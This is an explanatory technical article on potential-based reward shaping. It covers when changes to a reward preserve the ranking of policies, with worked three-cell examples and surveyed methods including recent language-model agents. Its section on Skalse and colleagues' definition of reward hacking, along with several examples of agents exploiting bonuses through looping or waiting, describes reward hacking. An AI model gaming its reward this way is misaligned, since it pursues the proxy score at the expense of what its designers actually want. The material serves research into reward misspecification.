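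The 1999 proof assumes that the adversary can use any transition between any two states, but someone who designs a reward for a robot in a building knows that the robot can't jump from one room to a distant one. Jenner and colleagues mostly remove this limitation by letting the designer rule out as many transitions as she likes, which the adversary then can't use. Potential shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every remaining task, provided that wherever the agent might reach two different next states, separate actions could lead to them. So a designer who knows the floor plan but not the position of every obstacle still can't safely add a plain bonus.

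The adversary must choose the true reward as well as the transitions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an example with two rewards that are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one particular state. The first reward gives 1 if the agent then stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the second reward swaps these amounts. No potential turns one into the other, even combined with a change of scale. Yet they rank all policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities are. Under either reward, a policy's return is the discounted number of times it takes that action, multiplied by the average reward for taking it. This average differs between the two rewards but does not depend on the policy. If the first reward is the true one, adding the second minus the first is harmless under all dynamics,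 although it is not a difference of potentials. It is harmful only for some other true reward.

The theorem shows that only shaping rewards that come from a potential are safe for a designer who knows nothing about the task. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take it to mean that every useful shaping reward must come from a potential, which is a stronger claim. In a known task, another kind of bonus can be safe, like the bonus of 0.1 with a goal reward of 1. The designer then has to show that the bonus is safe in that task, and recheck the argument whenever the goal reward, the discount factor or the environment changes.

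### Episodes that start in different states

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can change the ranking of individual episodes. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of an episode that begins in s₀, so two episodes with the same starting state keep their order and the difference between their returns. If their starting states have different potentials, shaping subtracts different amounts, which can reverse their order.

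Suppose the three-cell task begins in A or B with equal probability, and the potentials are still 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B. An episode that goes straight from A to G has a true return of 0.9 and a shaped return of 0.7. One that goes straight from B to G has a true return of 1 and a shaped return of 0.4. The second episode has the higher true return but the lower shaped return.

Every policy starts in each of the two starting states equally often, so every expected return falls by the mean potential, (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, and the ranking stays the same. Direct goes from 0.95 to 0.55, Wandering from 0.80 to 0.40, Hesitant from 0.66 to 0.26, and Looping from 0 to −0.40.

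The difference matters when people compare whole episodes, for example to teach a program which behaviour they prefer. Comparisons based on the shaped return can contradict those based on the true return, even though both rewards have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call a potential k-initial if it has the same value k in every starting state. With such a potential, the shaped return of every episode is exactly k less than its true return, so both returns rank episodes in the same order.

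It also matters when a designer estimates the return of a policy from a few episodes. If Direct happens to start in B every time and Wandering in A, their average shaped returns are 0.40 and close to 0.56, so Wandering appears better. The true returns from the same episodes would average 1 for Direct and about 0.76 for Wandering, which is the right order. The error shrinks with more episodes and disappears if the designer tests both policies from the same set of starting states.

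## Which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged

Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even when the designer knows neither the true reward nor the environment. A designer who knows the environment exactly can safely make other changes too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, for a given environment and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are potential shaping, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

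### Scaling and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every policy's expected return by 10, so the ranking stays the same. The factor has to apply to the whole reward, because multiplying only the collision penalty, for example, changes how much collisions count relative to the rest of the reward.

For an example of redistribution, suppose the floor of cell A is slippery, so a move to the right reaches B with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in A with probability 0.2. The designer adds 0.1 to the reward when the agent reaches B and subtracts 0.4 when it slips. Lucky episodes now have higher returns and unlucky ones lower, but every policy keeps its expected return because the average change per attempt is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. No potential function could produce this change. Slipping and deliberately staying both take the agent from A to A, so potential shaping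 would add the same amount to both, whereas this change subtracts 0.4 only when the agent slips.

Redistribution also allows any reward on a transition that never happens. In the three-cell task, no move leads straight from A to G, so a reward of a million for that transition doesn't change the ranking of policies.

This freedom depends on having the right transition probabilities. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down until a move right from A succeeds only 20% of the time. The redistribution now changes the reward for each attempt by an average of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.30. An agent that keeps trying has a true return of 0.64 but a shaped return of −0.43, so the shaped reward ranks it below staying in A forever, which returns 0. Skalse and Abate show that whenever the assumed probabilities differ from the real ones, some redistribution keeps the ranking of policies under the assumed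 probabilities but changes which policies are optimal under the real ones.

Skalse and Abate prove the same about the discount factor in potential shaping, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. An error smaller than leaving the factor out can also change the ranking. Suppose the potentials are 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B, and the designer computes the shaping with a factor of 0.99 while the agent discounts at 0.9. Direct then has a shaped return of 0.46, below Looping's 0.51. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because people often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily.

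*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that if two rewards agree on the ranking of policies for one distribution of starting states, they agree for every distribution. The ranking itself can still depend on where the agent starts, as it did for Wandering and Hesitant.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state. If a room in the building is permanently locked, the designer can change the rewards inside it in any way without affecting the ranking, so the three permitted changes are no longer the only ones that preserve it. Skalse and Abate state the theorem for discount factors up to and including 1, but their proof uses 1/(1 − γ), which is finite only when γ is below 1, so tasks without discounting need a separate argument.

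### Why no other change works

The proof describes a policy by its visit counts. These are the discounted expected visits that Grześ counted for each state, split up by the action the policy takes there. The three-cell task has four such counts:

| Policy | Stay in A | Right in A | Left in B | Right in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Wandering | 0 | 1.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hesitant | 6.55 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.31 |
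| Looping | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Always staying | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy's expected return is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the expected reward for that action. The true reward is 1 for moving right in B and 0 for everything else, so each policy's expected return is its last entry. The reward affects this sum only through each action's expected reward, so redistribution that keeps those expected rewards the same doesn't change the ranking of policies.

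The four counts can't vary independently, because an agent can leave a cell only as often as it arrives there. Arrivals in B come from moves right in A, one step earlier, so for every policy

(left in B) + (right in B) − 0.9 × (right in A) = 0.

For the wandering policy, the two sides of the equation are 0.76 + 0.76 and 0.9 × 1.68, which are equal apart from rounding. If the designer subtracts 0.6 from the reward of both actions in B and adds 0.9 × 0.6 to the reward for moving from A to B, then by the equation these changes add up to 0 for every policy. A potential of 0.6 at B would make the same changes. Cell A has a similar equation, with a 1 in place of the 0 because every episode starts there, and that equation corresponds to the potential of A.

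Potential shaping therefore adds multiples of equations that every policy's visit counts satisfy. Skalse and Abate prove that there are no further equations. With |S| states and |A| actions per state, there are |S| × |A| visit counts and one equation for each state, and the policies' counts vary in every remaining dimension. Any other change to the expected rewards therefore changes different policies' returns by different amounts.

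If two rewards rank all policies the same way, their expected returns must be related by J₂ = aJ₁ + b, with a positive. Scaling the reward accounts for a and potential shaping for b. The relation must be linear because a policy whose visit counts lie exactly halfway between those of two others has an expected return halfway between theirs under every reward. Cubing every policy's expected return would preserve the order but move that policy's return away from the middle, so no reward function can do this to all policies.

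In the three-cell task, every policy's counts are a weighted average of those of Direct, Looping and always staying, so the policies fill a triangle with these three at its corners. Wandering's counts weight Direct's by 84% and Looping's by 16%, while Hesitant's weight Direct's by 34% and those of always staying by 66%. The expected returns at the corners determine all the others, and therefore the ranking. Under the true reward, they are 0.9 for Direct and 0 for the other two.

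### Keeping the best policy and keeping the order

The bonus of 0.1 for each step forward kept Direct as the best policy but moved Looping above Hesitant, so it was not an order-preserving change.

The difference between the two properties is easiest to see in how much return a single mistake loses. An action's shortfall is the expected return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, so an optimal action has a shortfall of 0. Under the true reward, staying in A has a shortfall of 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09, and turning left in B has a shortfall of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The expected return of any policy equals the best possible return minus the shortfalls of its actions, each multiplied by its visit count. Looping, for example, has a visit count of 4.74 for turning left, so it loses 4.74 × 0.19 = 0.90, which is all of the best possible return.

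A change to the reward keeps the same best policy as long as both shortfalls stay positive. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the general version. The designer can choose any new value for each state, then set the rewards so that the old optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. To keep the policies in the same order as well, the designer has to keep the shortfalls in the same proportion, because the changes that preserve the order either leave the shortfalls alone (potential shaping and redistribution) or multiply them all by the same factor (scaling).

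The bonus of 0.1 changes the shortfalls to 0.109 for staying and 0.119 for turning left. Without the bonus, the shortfall for turning left was about twice the shortfall for staying, and now it is only slightly larger. That is why Looping gains so much on Hesitant. The shortfall for turning left keeps shrinking as the bonus grows, and it reaches 0 when the bonus is about 0.268, the threshold found earlier.

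Jenner and colleagues prove that if a fixed addition F keeps the optimal policies the same for every possible true reward, it also keeps the whole ranking the same. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because the proposition requires F to work with every true reward, not just a particular one. One such reward is 0 everywhere, which makes all policies optimal. If F keeps them all optimal, they must all have the same expected return under F alone. F therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, whatever the true reward is, and can't change any ranking.

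The plain bonus doesn't meet this requirement. A bonus of 0.1 adds 0.19 to Direct's return and 0.53 to Looping's, so it changes the optimal policy when the true reward is 0 everywhere, and also when the goal reward is positive but below about 0.37. With a goal reward of 1, Direct stays optimal. Checking that the optimal policy is unchanged for one true reward therefore doesn't establish that the rest of the ranking is unchanged, but showing this for every true reward does.

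### Adding a constant to every reward

Skalse and Abate treat adding a constant as a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. In a task that never ends, it raises every policy's expected return equally. But when the agent gets an extra 0.2 per step only until it reaches G, as in the earlier example, the constant does more than put staying in A ahead of Direct. It exactly reverses the ranking of the four policies:

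| Policy | True return | With 0.2 per step until G |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| Wandering | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| Hesitant | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Looping | 0 | 2.00 |

This is consistent with the theorem because the designer adds the constant only until the agent reaches G, not to every reward. The policies that reach G soonest therefore receive the least extra reward. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by defining the potential of every terminal state as 0.

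A designer can make this mistake with a change that looks cosmetic, such as adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative. If episodes can differ in length, this rewards the agent for taking longer, because it collects the constant at every step.

### Capping and squashing scores

Designers sometimes cap rewards at a maximum, or apply a function such as the square root that compresses large values more than small ones, so that a few very large rewards don't dominate training. These changes can alter the ranking of policies even though a better outcome never gets a lower score than a worse one, because a policy usually leads to a mixture of outcomes.

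Suppose one policy always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected score, 2.5. If the designer caps scores at 3, the second policy's expected score falls to 1.5, and the first ranks higher. Taking the square root of the scores also reverses the ranking, even though it keeps all scores distinct. The first policy then gets 1.41 and the second averages 1.12. The argument about visit counts explains why. If the same action can lead to several outcomes with any probabilities, the only functions of the score that always preserve the ranking are straight lines with a positive slope.

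Capping the reward at each step can change the ranking of policies even when nothing is random. With γ = 0.9, a path that earns 5 on its first move and then nothing has a return of 5, while a path that earns 2 on each of its first two moves and then nothing has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. A cap of 3 per step lowers the first return to 3 and leaves the second at 3.8, so the second path now ranks higher.

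A designer can also use a cap to change the ranking on purpose. Suppose the scores come from an imperfect automatic judge, and outcomes it scores at 5 are worth only 1. The gamble then has a true expected value of 0.5, so the policy that always scores 2 is better, and the cap corrects the ranking. But if the scores of 5 were accurate, the cap makes the agent lose 0.5 on average each time it faces this choice. A designer who adds a cap assumes that the highest scores are the least reliable, and needs evidence about the judge's errors to check that assumption.

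### Rewards that never move in opposite directions

A designer might only need improvements in shaped return never to come with a loss in true return, which is a weaker requirement than identical rankings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study this requirement in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Even when two rewards are unhackable, two policies can have equal returns under one and different returns under the other.

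This condition is hardly any weaker. The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains at least one policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility. Taken literally, it would imply that a reward and its potential-shaped version are hackable, but they aren't, because they rank policies the same way.

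The three-cell task shows why the true and shaped rewards rarely disagree only about ties, which would be harmless. Under the true reward, Looping ties with always staying. A bonus of only 0.01 for each step forward breaks that tie and gives Looping a shaped return of 0.053. Another policy moves right in B and, in A, moves right with probability 0.005 and otherwise stays, so it eventually reaches G. Its true return of 0.043 is higher than Looping's, but its shaped return of 0.044 is lower.

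The same thing happens with any change that does not preserve the order of policies. Each reward divides the triangle of policies into parallel lines of equal expected return. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, every policy inside the triangle has nearby policies that are better than it under one reward and worse under the other. If the lines run in the same direction, the two rewards rank all policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

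The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues study the policies whose expected return is within some small distance of the best, and also the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Both sets have volume, however small the tolerance, so the theorem applies to both. It covers, for example, an agent that explores by acting randomly 1% of the time.

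The result is different for a finite set of policies, which has no volume. For example, if the agent can use only deterministic policies, which never choose at random, its options in the three-cell task are in effect Direct, Looping and always staying. Their true returns are 0.9, 0 and 0, and with a bonus of 0.1 their shaped returns are 1.09, 0.53 and 0. The bonus breaks the tie between Looping and always staying but doesn't reverse the order of any two policies, so the two rewards are unhackable on this set, even though they are hackable on the set of all policies.

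Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first, ranks the policies differently and doesn't make them all equal. To find it, they gradually change the first reward into another that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies must tie, and the reward at that point is the second reward.

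Their cleaning robot example shows how easily a simplified reward can be hackable. The robot decides which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choices are deterministic, because cleaning one more of those rooms adds at least as much true value as leaving the kitchen dirty loses. But this reward becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 under both this reward and the true one, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under this reward and 1 under the true one.

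The theorem guarantees that some pair of policies gets reversed, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. With the bonus of 0.01, the reversed policy has a true return of only 0.043, and an agent that improves steadily is unlikely to end up near either policy in the pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also point out that the definition treats a policy that does well on the true reward and badly on the shaped one the same as the opposite case, although the first is usually less of a concern because training is unlikely to find such a policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand in nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

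### Measuring how far two rankings differ

Nearly every practical change to a reward reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, so it helps to know how much a designer could lose from the reversals. The numerical difference between the two reward functions doesn't measure this loss. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Negating a very small reward barely changes its values but reverses the whole ranking.

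The same paper describes a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, which avoid both problems by removing the differences that don't affect the ranking before comparing what is left. One member of the family works as follows:

1. Replace each reward by the expected reward of each action in each state, which removes redistribution.
2. Among all the rewards that potential shaping could produce from this one, choose the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
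3. Divide the result by its size, which removes scaling.
4. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 2 if they rank them in opposite orders. If all policies tie under a reward, the second step turns that reward into 0 and the third step leaves it unchanged. Jenner and colleagues credit Gleave and colleagues with the idea of choosing one standard representative before comparing rewards, but criticise the earlier method for also comparing rewards on transitions that can't happen, which can make two rewards seem much further apart than they are.

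The distance limits how much true return someone can lose by trusting the shaped reward. Suppose a designer replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ has at least as high a shaped return. If the two standardised rewards were identical, the true return couldn't fall. Any loss must therefore come from the difference between them, and it satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ c × d × D.

Here J is the expected true return, c is the size of the true reward after the second step, d is the distance between the two rewards, and D is the largest distance between the visit counts of any two policies. In the three-cell task c is 0.170 and D is 12.25, so the loss is at most 2.08 times the distance. The table compares this limit with the largest loss that is actually possible:

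| Bonus per step forward | Distance | Limit on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.634 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 1.411 | 2.940 | 0.900 |

With a bonus of 0.1, the largest loss comes from switching to Looping from a policy that moves right in A with probability 0.085 and always moves right in B. Both have a shaped return of about 0.53, but the true return falls from 0.435 to 0. The limit is close to the actual largest loss for the smallest bonus. It isn't useful for the largest bonus, because no policy has a true return above 0.9 to lose.

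The limit can also be stated independently of the reward's units. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, the loss is at most a constant times the distance. The constant depends on the environment and the discount factor but not on the two rewards, and in the three-cell task it is about 2.3. It exists because the visit counts vary across policies in every direction a standardised reward can take, so a standardised reward of a given size always produces at least a minimum gap.

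These limits cover every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would produce, so they can be much more pessimistic than experience with a particular algorithm would suggest. Following the four steps exactly also requires the transition probabilities and a complete table of rewards. A designer can realistically get these for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera. For the robot, the designer can at best compare the two rankings on a sample of policies.

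## Changing potentials, action bonuses and other cases where the guarantee can fail

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, which is a good reason to use it when a designer can't measure how much a reward distorts that ranking. But the proof assumes that each state has one fixed potential and that the formula uses the learner's own discount factor. Many designers want something more flexible, such as a potential that improves during training, advice about actions, or a bonus for exploring. Bahrpeyma sorts such methods by what they still guarantee. Some preserve the optimal policies exactly, some recover them only in the limit, and some are supported only by experiments. In most cases, we can tell whether the guarantee holds by writing out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. It holds if what remains after terms cancel doesn't depend on what the agent does.

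### Potentials that change during training

A program might start with a rough potential and refine it as the agent learns. One method that Bahrpeyma lists, by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change at every step if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential at the moment the agent leaves s and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential at the moment it arrives in s′. The next departure from s′ also uses Φₜ₊₁, so the two terms cancel as before. The sum is −Φ₀(first state), provided the potentials stay bounded and the state that ends the episode has a potential of 0. The whole ranking of policies is therefore unchanged.

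The timing is easy to get wrong. In the three-cell task, suppose A has a potential of 0, and B has a potential of 0.6 while the agent is elsewhere but only 0.2 once it arrives, because the program assigns higher potentials to places the agent hasn't just seen. With the correct timing, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 0.2. Direct and Looping keep their true returns of 0.90 and 0. If the program instead uses the potentials from the start of each move for both states, moving to B adds 0.54, and leaving it still subtracts only 0.2. Direct then has a shaped return of 1.26, which is lower than Looping's 1.89.

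A similar error can occur in algorithms that store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. Suppose the program stored its transitions when the potentials were 0.2 at A and 0.6 at B, and both have since doubled. If it updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.88 and going back earns −0.24. Looping's shaped return is then 3.49, compared with 1.24 for Direct. Bahrpeyma points out that updating both potentials avoids this, because every stored reward is then an ordinary difference of the current potential. But the rewards change again at the next update, so the learner is trained on a sequence of problems with the same optimal policies but different values.

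Bahrpeyma is cautious about potentials computed from the agent's own value estimates, stored experience or current policy. The shaping rewards of a completed episode still telescope, but the reward for a given transition now depends on the learner's state as well as the environment's. Bahrpeyma therefore argues that the theorem applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and that this alone does not justify claiming policy invariance in the original task. An algorithm that keeps one value estimate per state will mix rewards from different versions of the potential, and the theorem does not guarantee that its estimates will converge.

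Some potentials seem to change during an episode but follow a fixed rule. For example, a robot's potential may depend on which step of a plan it has reached. Including the plan step in the state makes this ordinary potential shaping.

### Potentials for actions

Sometimes the designer knows which action is good but not which states are promising. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the shaping reward

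F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(first state, first action), and the agent chooses its first action. Shaping therefore lowers the value of each action by that action's own potential, which can make a recommended action look worse.

In cell B, moving right is worth 1, and stepping back and then going straight to G is worth 0.81. To recommend moving right, the designer gives it a potential of 0.5 and gives every other action 0. The shaped value of moving right is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while that of stepping back is still 0.81, so an agent that picks the action with the larger shaped value steps back. To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action. It then compares 0.5 + 0.5 with 0.81 + 0 and moves right. Forbes and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on this correction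 as well as on the change to the reward.

Advice in this form can also cancel out. If an expert recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the undiscounted shaping reward for following the advice from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to solve this by letting the expert specify any bonus directly and having the program find a potential that would produce it.

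Harutyunyan and colleagues' program learns a second value function alongside the main one, using the negative of the expert's bonus as its reward, and uses the current estimates as a changing potential Φ(s, a). Once Φ has converged, the Bellman equation gives Φ(s, a) as minus the bonus plus γ times the expected value of Φ(s′, a′). The potential difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals the bonus on average, so the agent receives the bonus the expert asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the discounted sum of these differences telescopes to minus the initial potential, so if all potentials start at 0, there is nothing to add back when choosing actions.

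The mistake is in where the sum starts. The initial potential is the remaining term only if the sequence of moves begins when training does. For a decision at a later time t, the remaining term is −Φₜ(s, a), and by then Φₜ has learned the long-run value of the bonus.

For example, with the plain bonus of 0.5 for each step forward, if the agent follows Looping until Φ converges, the potential of moving right in A is −2.63, so the remaining shaping rewards have a discounted sum of +2.63. For Direct, the sum is 0.95, which gives a shaped return of 1.85. Both policies' shaped returns are the same as with the unmodified bonus, under which Looping ranks first. Subtracting the initial potential of 0 does not prevent this, but adding the current Φₜ to each action's value would recover the true values.

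According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method does not always preserve optimal policies. The first action of a trajectory stays optimal, but later actions may not. Bahrpeyma therefore moves the method from the strongest class of guarantee to the weakest.

The original experiments favored the converted bonus, but they covered only two tasks, which can't establish a guarantee that is supposed to hold in all tasks. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner, an agent with a plain bonus for moving right or down got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a rewarding cycle. The agent with the converted bonus learned faster than one with no shaping. The converted bonus also gave the best results in a task where a moving cart has to balance a pole. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran each version 50 times, so the results are unlikely to be due to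 luck.

### Bonuses for novelty

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, so the same transition can earn a large bonus on the first visit and almost none on the tenth. No fixed potential over states can reproduce this change. Forbes and colleagues leave the bonus unchanged until the last move of the episode, then subtract the total bonus given so far, adjusted for discounting.

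If γ = 0.9 and an agent earns bonuses of 0.5 and 0.25 on the first two moves of a three-move episode, the deduction on the third move is 0.5/0.81 + 0.25/0.9 = 0.895. Its discounted value is 0.81 × 0.895 = 0.725, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses, 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25. The discounted shaping rewards therefore sum to 0 whichever path the agent takes.

The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what the agent has done so far. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but rewards for "empowerment" don't, because they measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have. Bahrpeyma also requires that the total bonus not depend on the agent's actions, but the theorem holds without this condition because the deduction cancels whatever total the agent has collected. Episodes must also end, because otherwise Looping could continue forever and never reach the deduction.

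Postponing the deduction makes it larger, by a factor of 1/γ with each step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first move of a 640-step episode requires a deduction of about 615 on the last. Forbes and colleagues also note that when the bonuses are always positive and the last reward is very negative, the agent may at first learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, although the goal is usually there. They reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is 0 on average.

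Forbes and colleagues also generalise the method to deduct each bonus at any later time, as long as the deductions add up to the full bonus by the end of the episode. With a delay of one step, the agent receives the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one. They prove that every optimality-preserving shaping reward of the potential form has an equivalent among the rewards this generalised method can produce.

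They tested these methods in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 grid in which an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for visiting a state was α/n, where n was the number of visits in that episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, delaying arrival at the goal by one step costs 0.005. Waiting in a cell for one more step earns 0.025/(n + 1), so it pays to wait until the agent has been in the cell four times. The table gives the results for these settings, with the average bonus subtracted in all the corrected versions:

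| Reward | Training steps to convergence | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Deduction at the end | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Deduction after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Deduction after 1 step | 1.7 million | 37.5 |

The agent with the plain bonus reached the goal but took far longer than necessary, as the calculation predicts. Deducting everything at the end removes the incentive to wait, but the agent trained this way still took 51 steps on average, because a guarantee about the optimal policies doesn't ensure that a learner will find one in the available time. Without subtracting the average bonus, the same method never learned to reach the goal reliably. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, Forbes and colleagues compared eight rewards, including one with no bonus, and the agents took between 35.9 and 37.4 steps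 on average with all of them. So the correction matters most when the plain bonus often makes waiting worthwhile.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues that works even if episodes never end or the bonus depends on future actions. It uses the agent's estimates of the true and bonus returns to adjust the reward whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, it kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, which the earlier corrections had failed to do. But the guarantee now assumes that the training algorithm follows only stable policies after it converges.

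### A discount factor that doesn't match

Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor for each reward in the pole-balancing task and chose values from 0.4 to 0.99. If a shaping formula keeps its own factor g while the learner discounts by γ, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rest is a bonus for arriving in s′, proportional to its potential. If g is too large and the potentials are positive, the agent gains by spending time in states with high potential. This is why leaving out γ could make Looping better than Direct in the earlier example.

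Negative potentials have the reverse effect. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9 and g = 1. The agent starts ten cells from a goal worth 1 and next to a pit that ends the episode with no true reward. Entering the pit earns a shaping reward of 10 at once. Walking to the goal earns 1 on each of ten moves, which is 6.51 after discounting, plus 0.39 for the goal, for a total of 6.90. The agent prefers the pit because the extra term penalises each move that ends far from the goal. With g = 0.9, the pit is still worth 10, but walking to the goal is worth 10.39.

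The size of the error depends on both the potentials and the gap between the two factors. With the smaller potentials of 0.2 and 0.6 in the three-cell task, g = 1 gives a return of 0.76 for Direct and 0.21 for Looping, so the best policy stays the same.

### Fading a bonus out

The last resort for an unsafe bonus is to multiply it by a weight that shrinks to zero during training, as in Behboudian and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier. Forbes and colleagues accept that this preserves optimality, but note that it does so by removing the shaping for part of training. Bahrpeyma therefore puts this method in a weaker class, in which the learner recovers the right solution only in the limit.

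The weight may have to fall a long way before the right policy becomes optimal. If a designer reduces the bonus in the three-cell task from 0.5 to 0 at a steady rate, Looping remains optimal for the first 46% of the reduction, until the bonus reaches 0.268. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.021, so Looping remains optimal for the first 96%. Most of the useful learning would then have to happen in the last 4% or after the bonus reaches 0.

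Potential shaping can also be faded out, though it keeps the ranking of policies without fading. If the weight changes during an episode, it has to multiply the potential rather than the shaping reward computed from it, so that the same weight applies when the agent enters a state and when it next leaves. If the weight changes only between episodes, it can multiply either one.

### Language models and other recent uses

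Language-model agents often receive a single reward after a long series of actions, so potentials are an attractive way to give them earlier feedback. Recent methods differ considerably in how much of the theorem still applies to them.

The method by Müller and Kudenko (2026) is the closest to the theorem. Bahrpeyma cites it as an example of guidance from vision-language models, which process both images and text. The model's preferences between recorded attempts change only the potential Φ, so a wrong judgement may slow learning but can't change the optimal policies, provided the program gets the timing right and the potential is 0 at the end of each episode. If the model supplied the reward directly, a wrong judgement could change the optimal policies.

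*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned potential to train an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The state consists of the agent's past actions and the current page. The potential is a second model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much of the task the agent has completed, based on a list of subgoals that another language model wrote. At each step the agent receives α times the increase in this estimate. It also receives a reward of 1 for completing the task.

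This shaping reward, α times the change in estimated progress, is a difference of potentials but doesn't meet other conditions for the guarantee. It omits γ, although the agent's return is discounted. The progress estimate also keeps changing during training, and it rises towards 1 at the end of a successful attempt, when it should return to 0. Even without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to α times the difference between the agent's final and initial progress, so a failed attempt earns partial credit.

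Suppose one policy succeeds in 50% of attempts and makes no progress in the others, while a second succeeds in 40% and completes two of three subgoals in the rest. If the estimates are accurate, their shaped returns are 0.5 + 0.5α and 0.4 + 0.8α. The less successful policy ranks higher if α is greater than 1/3.

Wang and colleagues call their approach pragmatic and distinguish it from classical potential shaping, but they also say that the shaping doesn't bias the optimal policy away from completing the task. They note that a separate model estimates the chance of final success and that the progress model learns only from successful attempts. Neither fact restores the guarantee, because the policy update still uses the shaping reward.

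The subgoals are informative but imperfect. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, and 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one subgoal. The complete training method raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open language model, from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. The best earlier open model had reached 38.4%. These success rates are for the whole method, so they don't measure how much the shaping contributed.

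In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train language models to write proofs for Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics and can check each proof step exactly. The state is the proof so far, and each action adds one step. They interpret their method as a "discrete approximation" of potential shaping, where Φ is the probability that the current proof can still be completed, and is 0 after an error.

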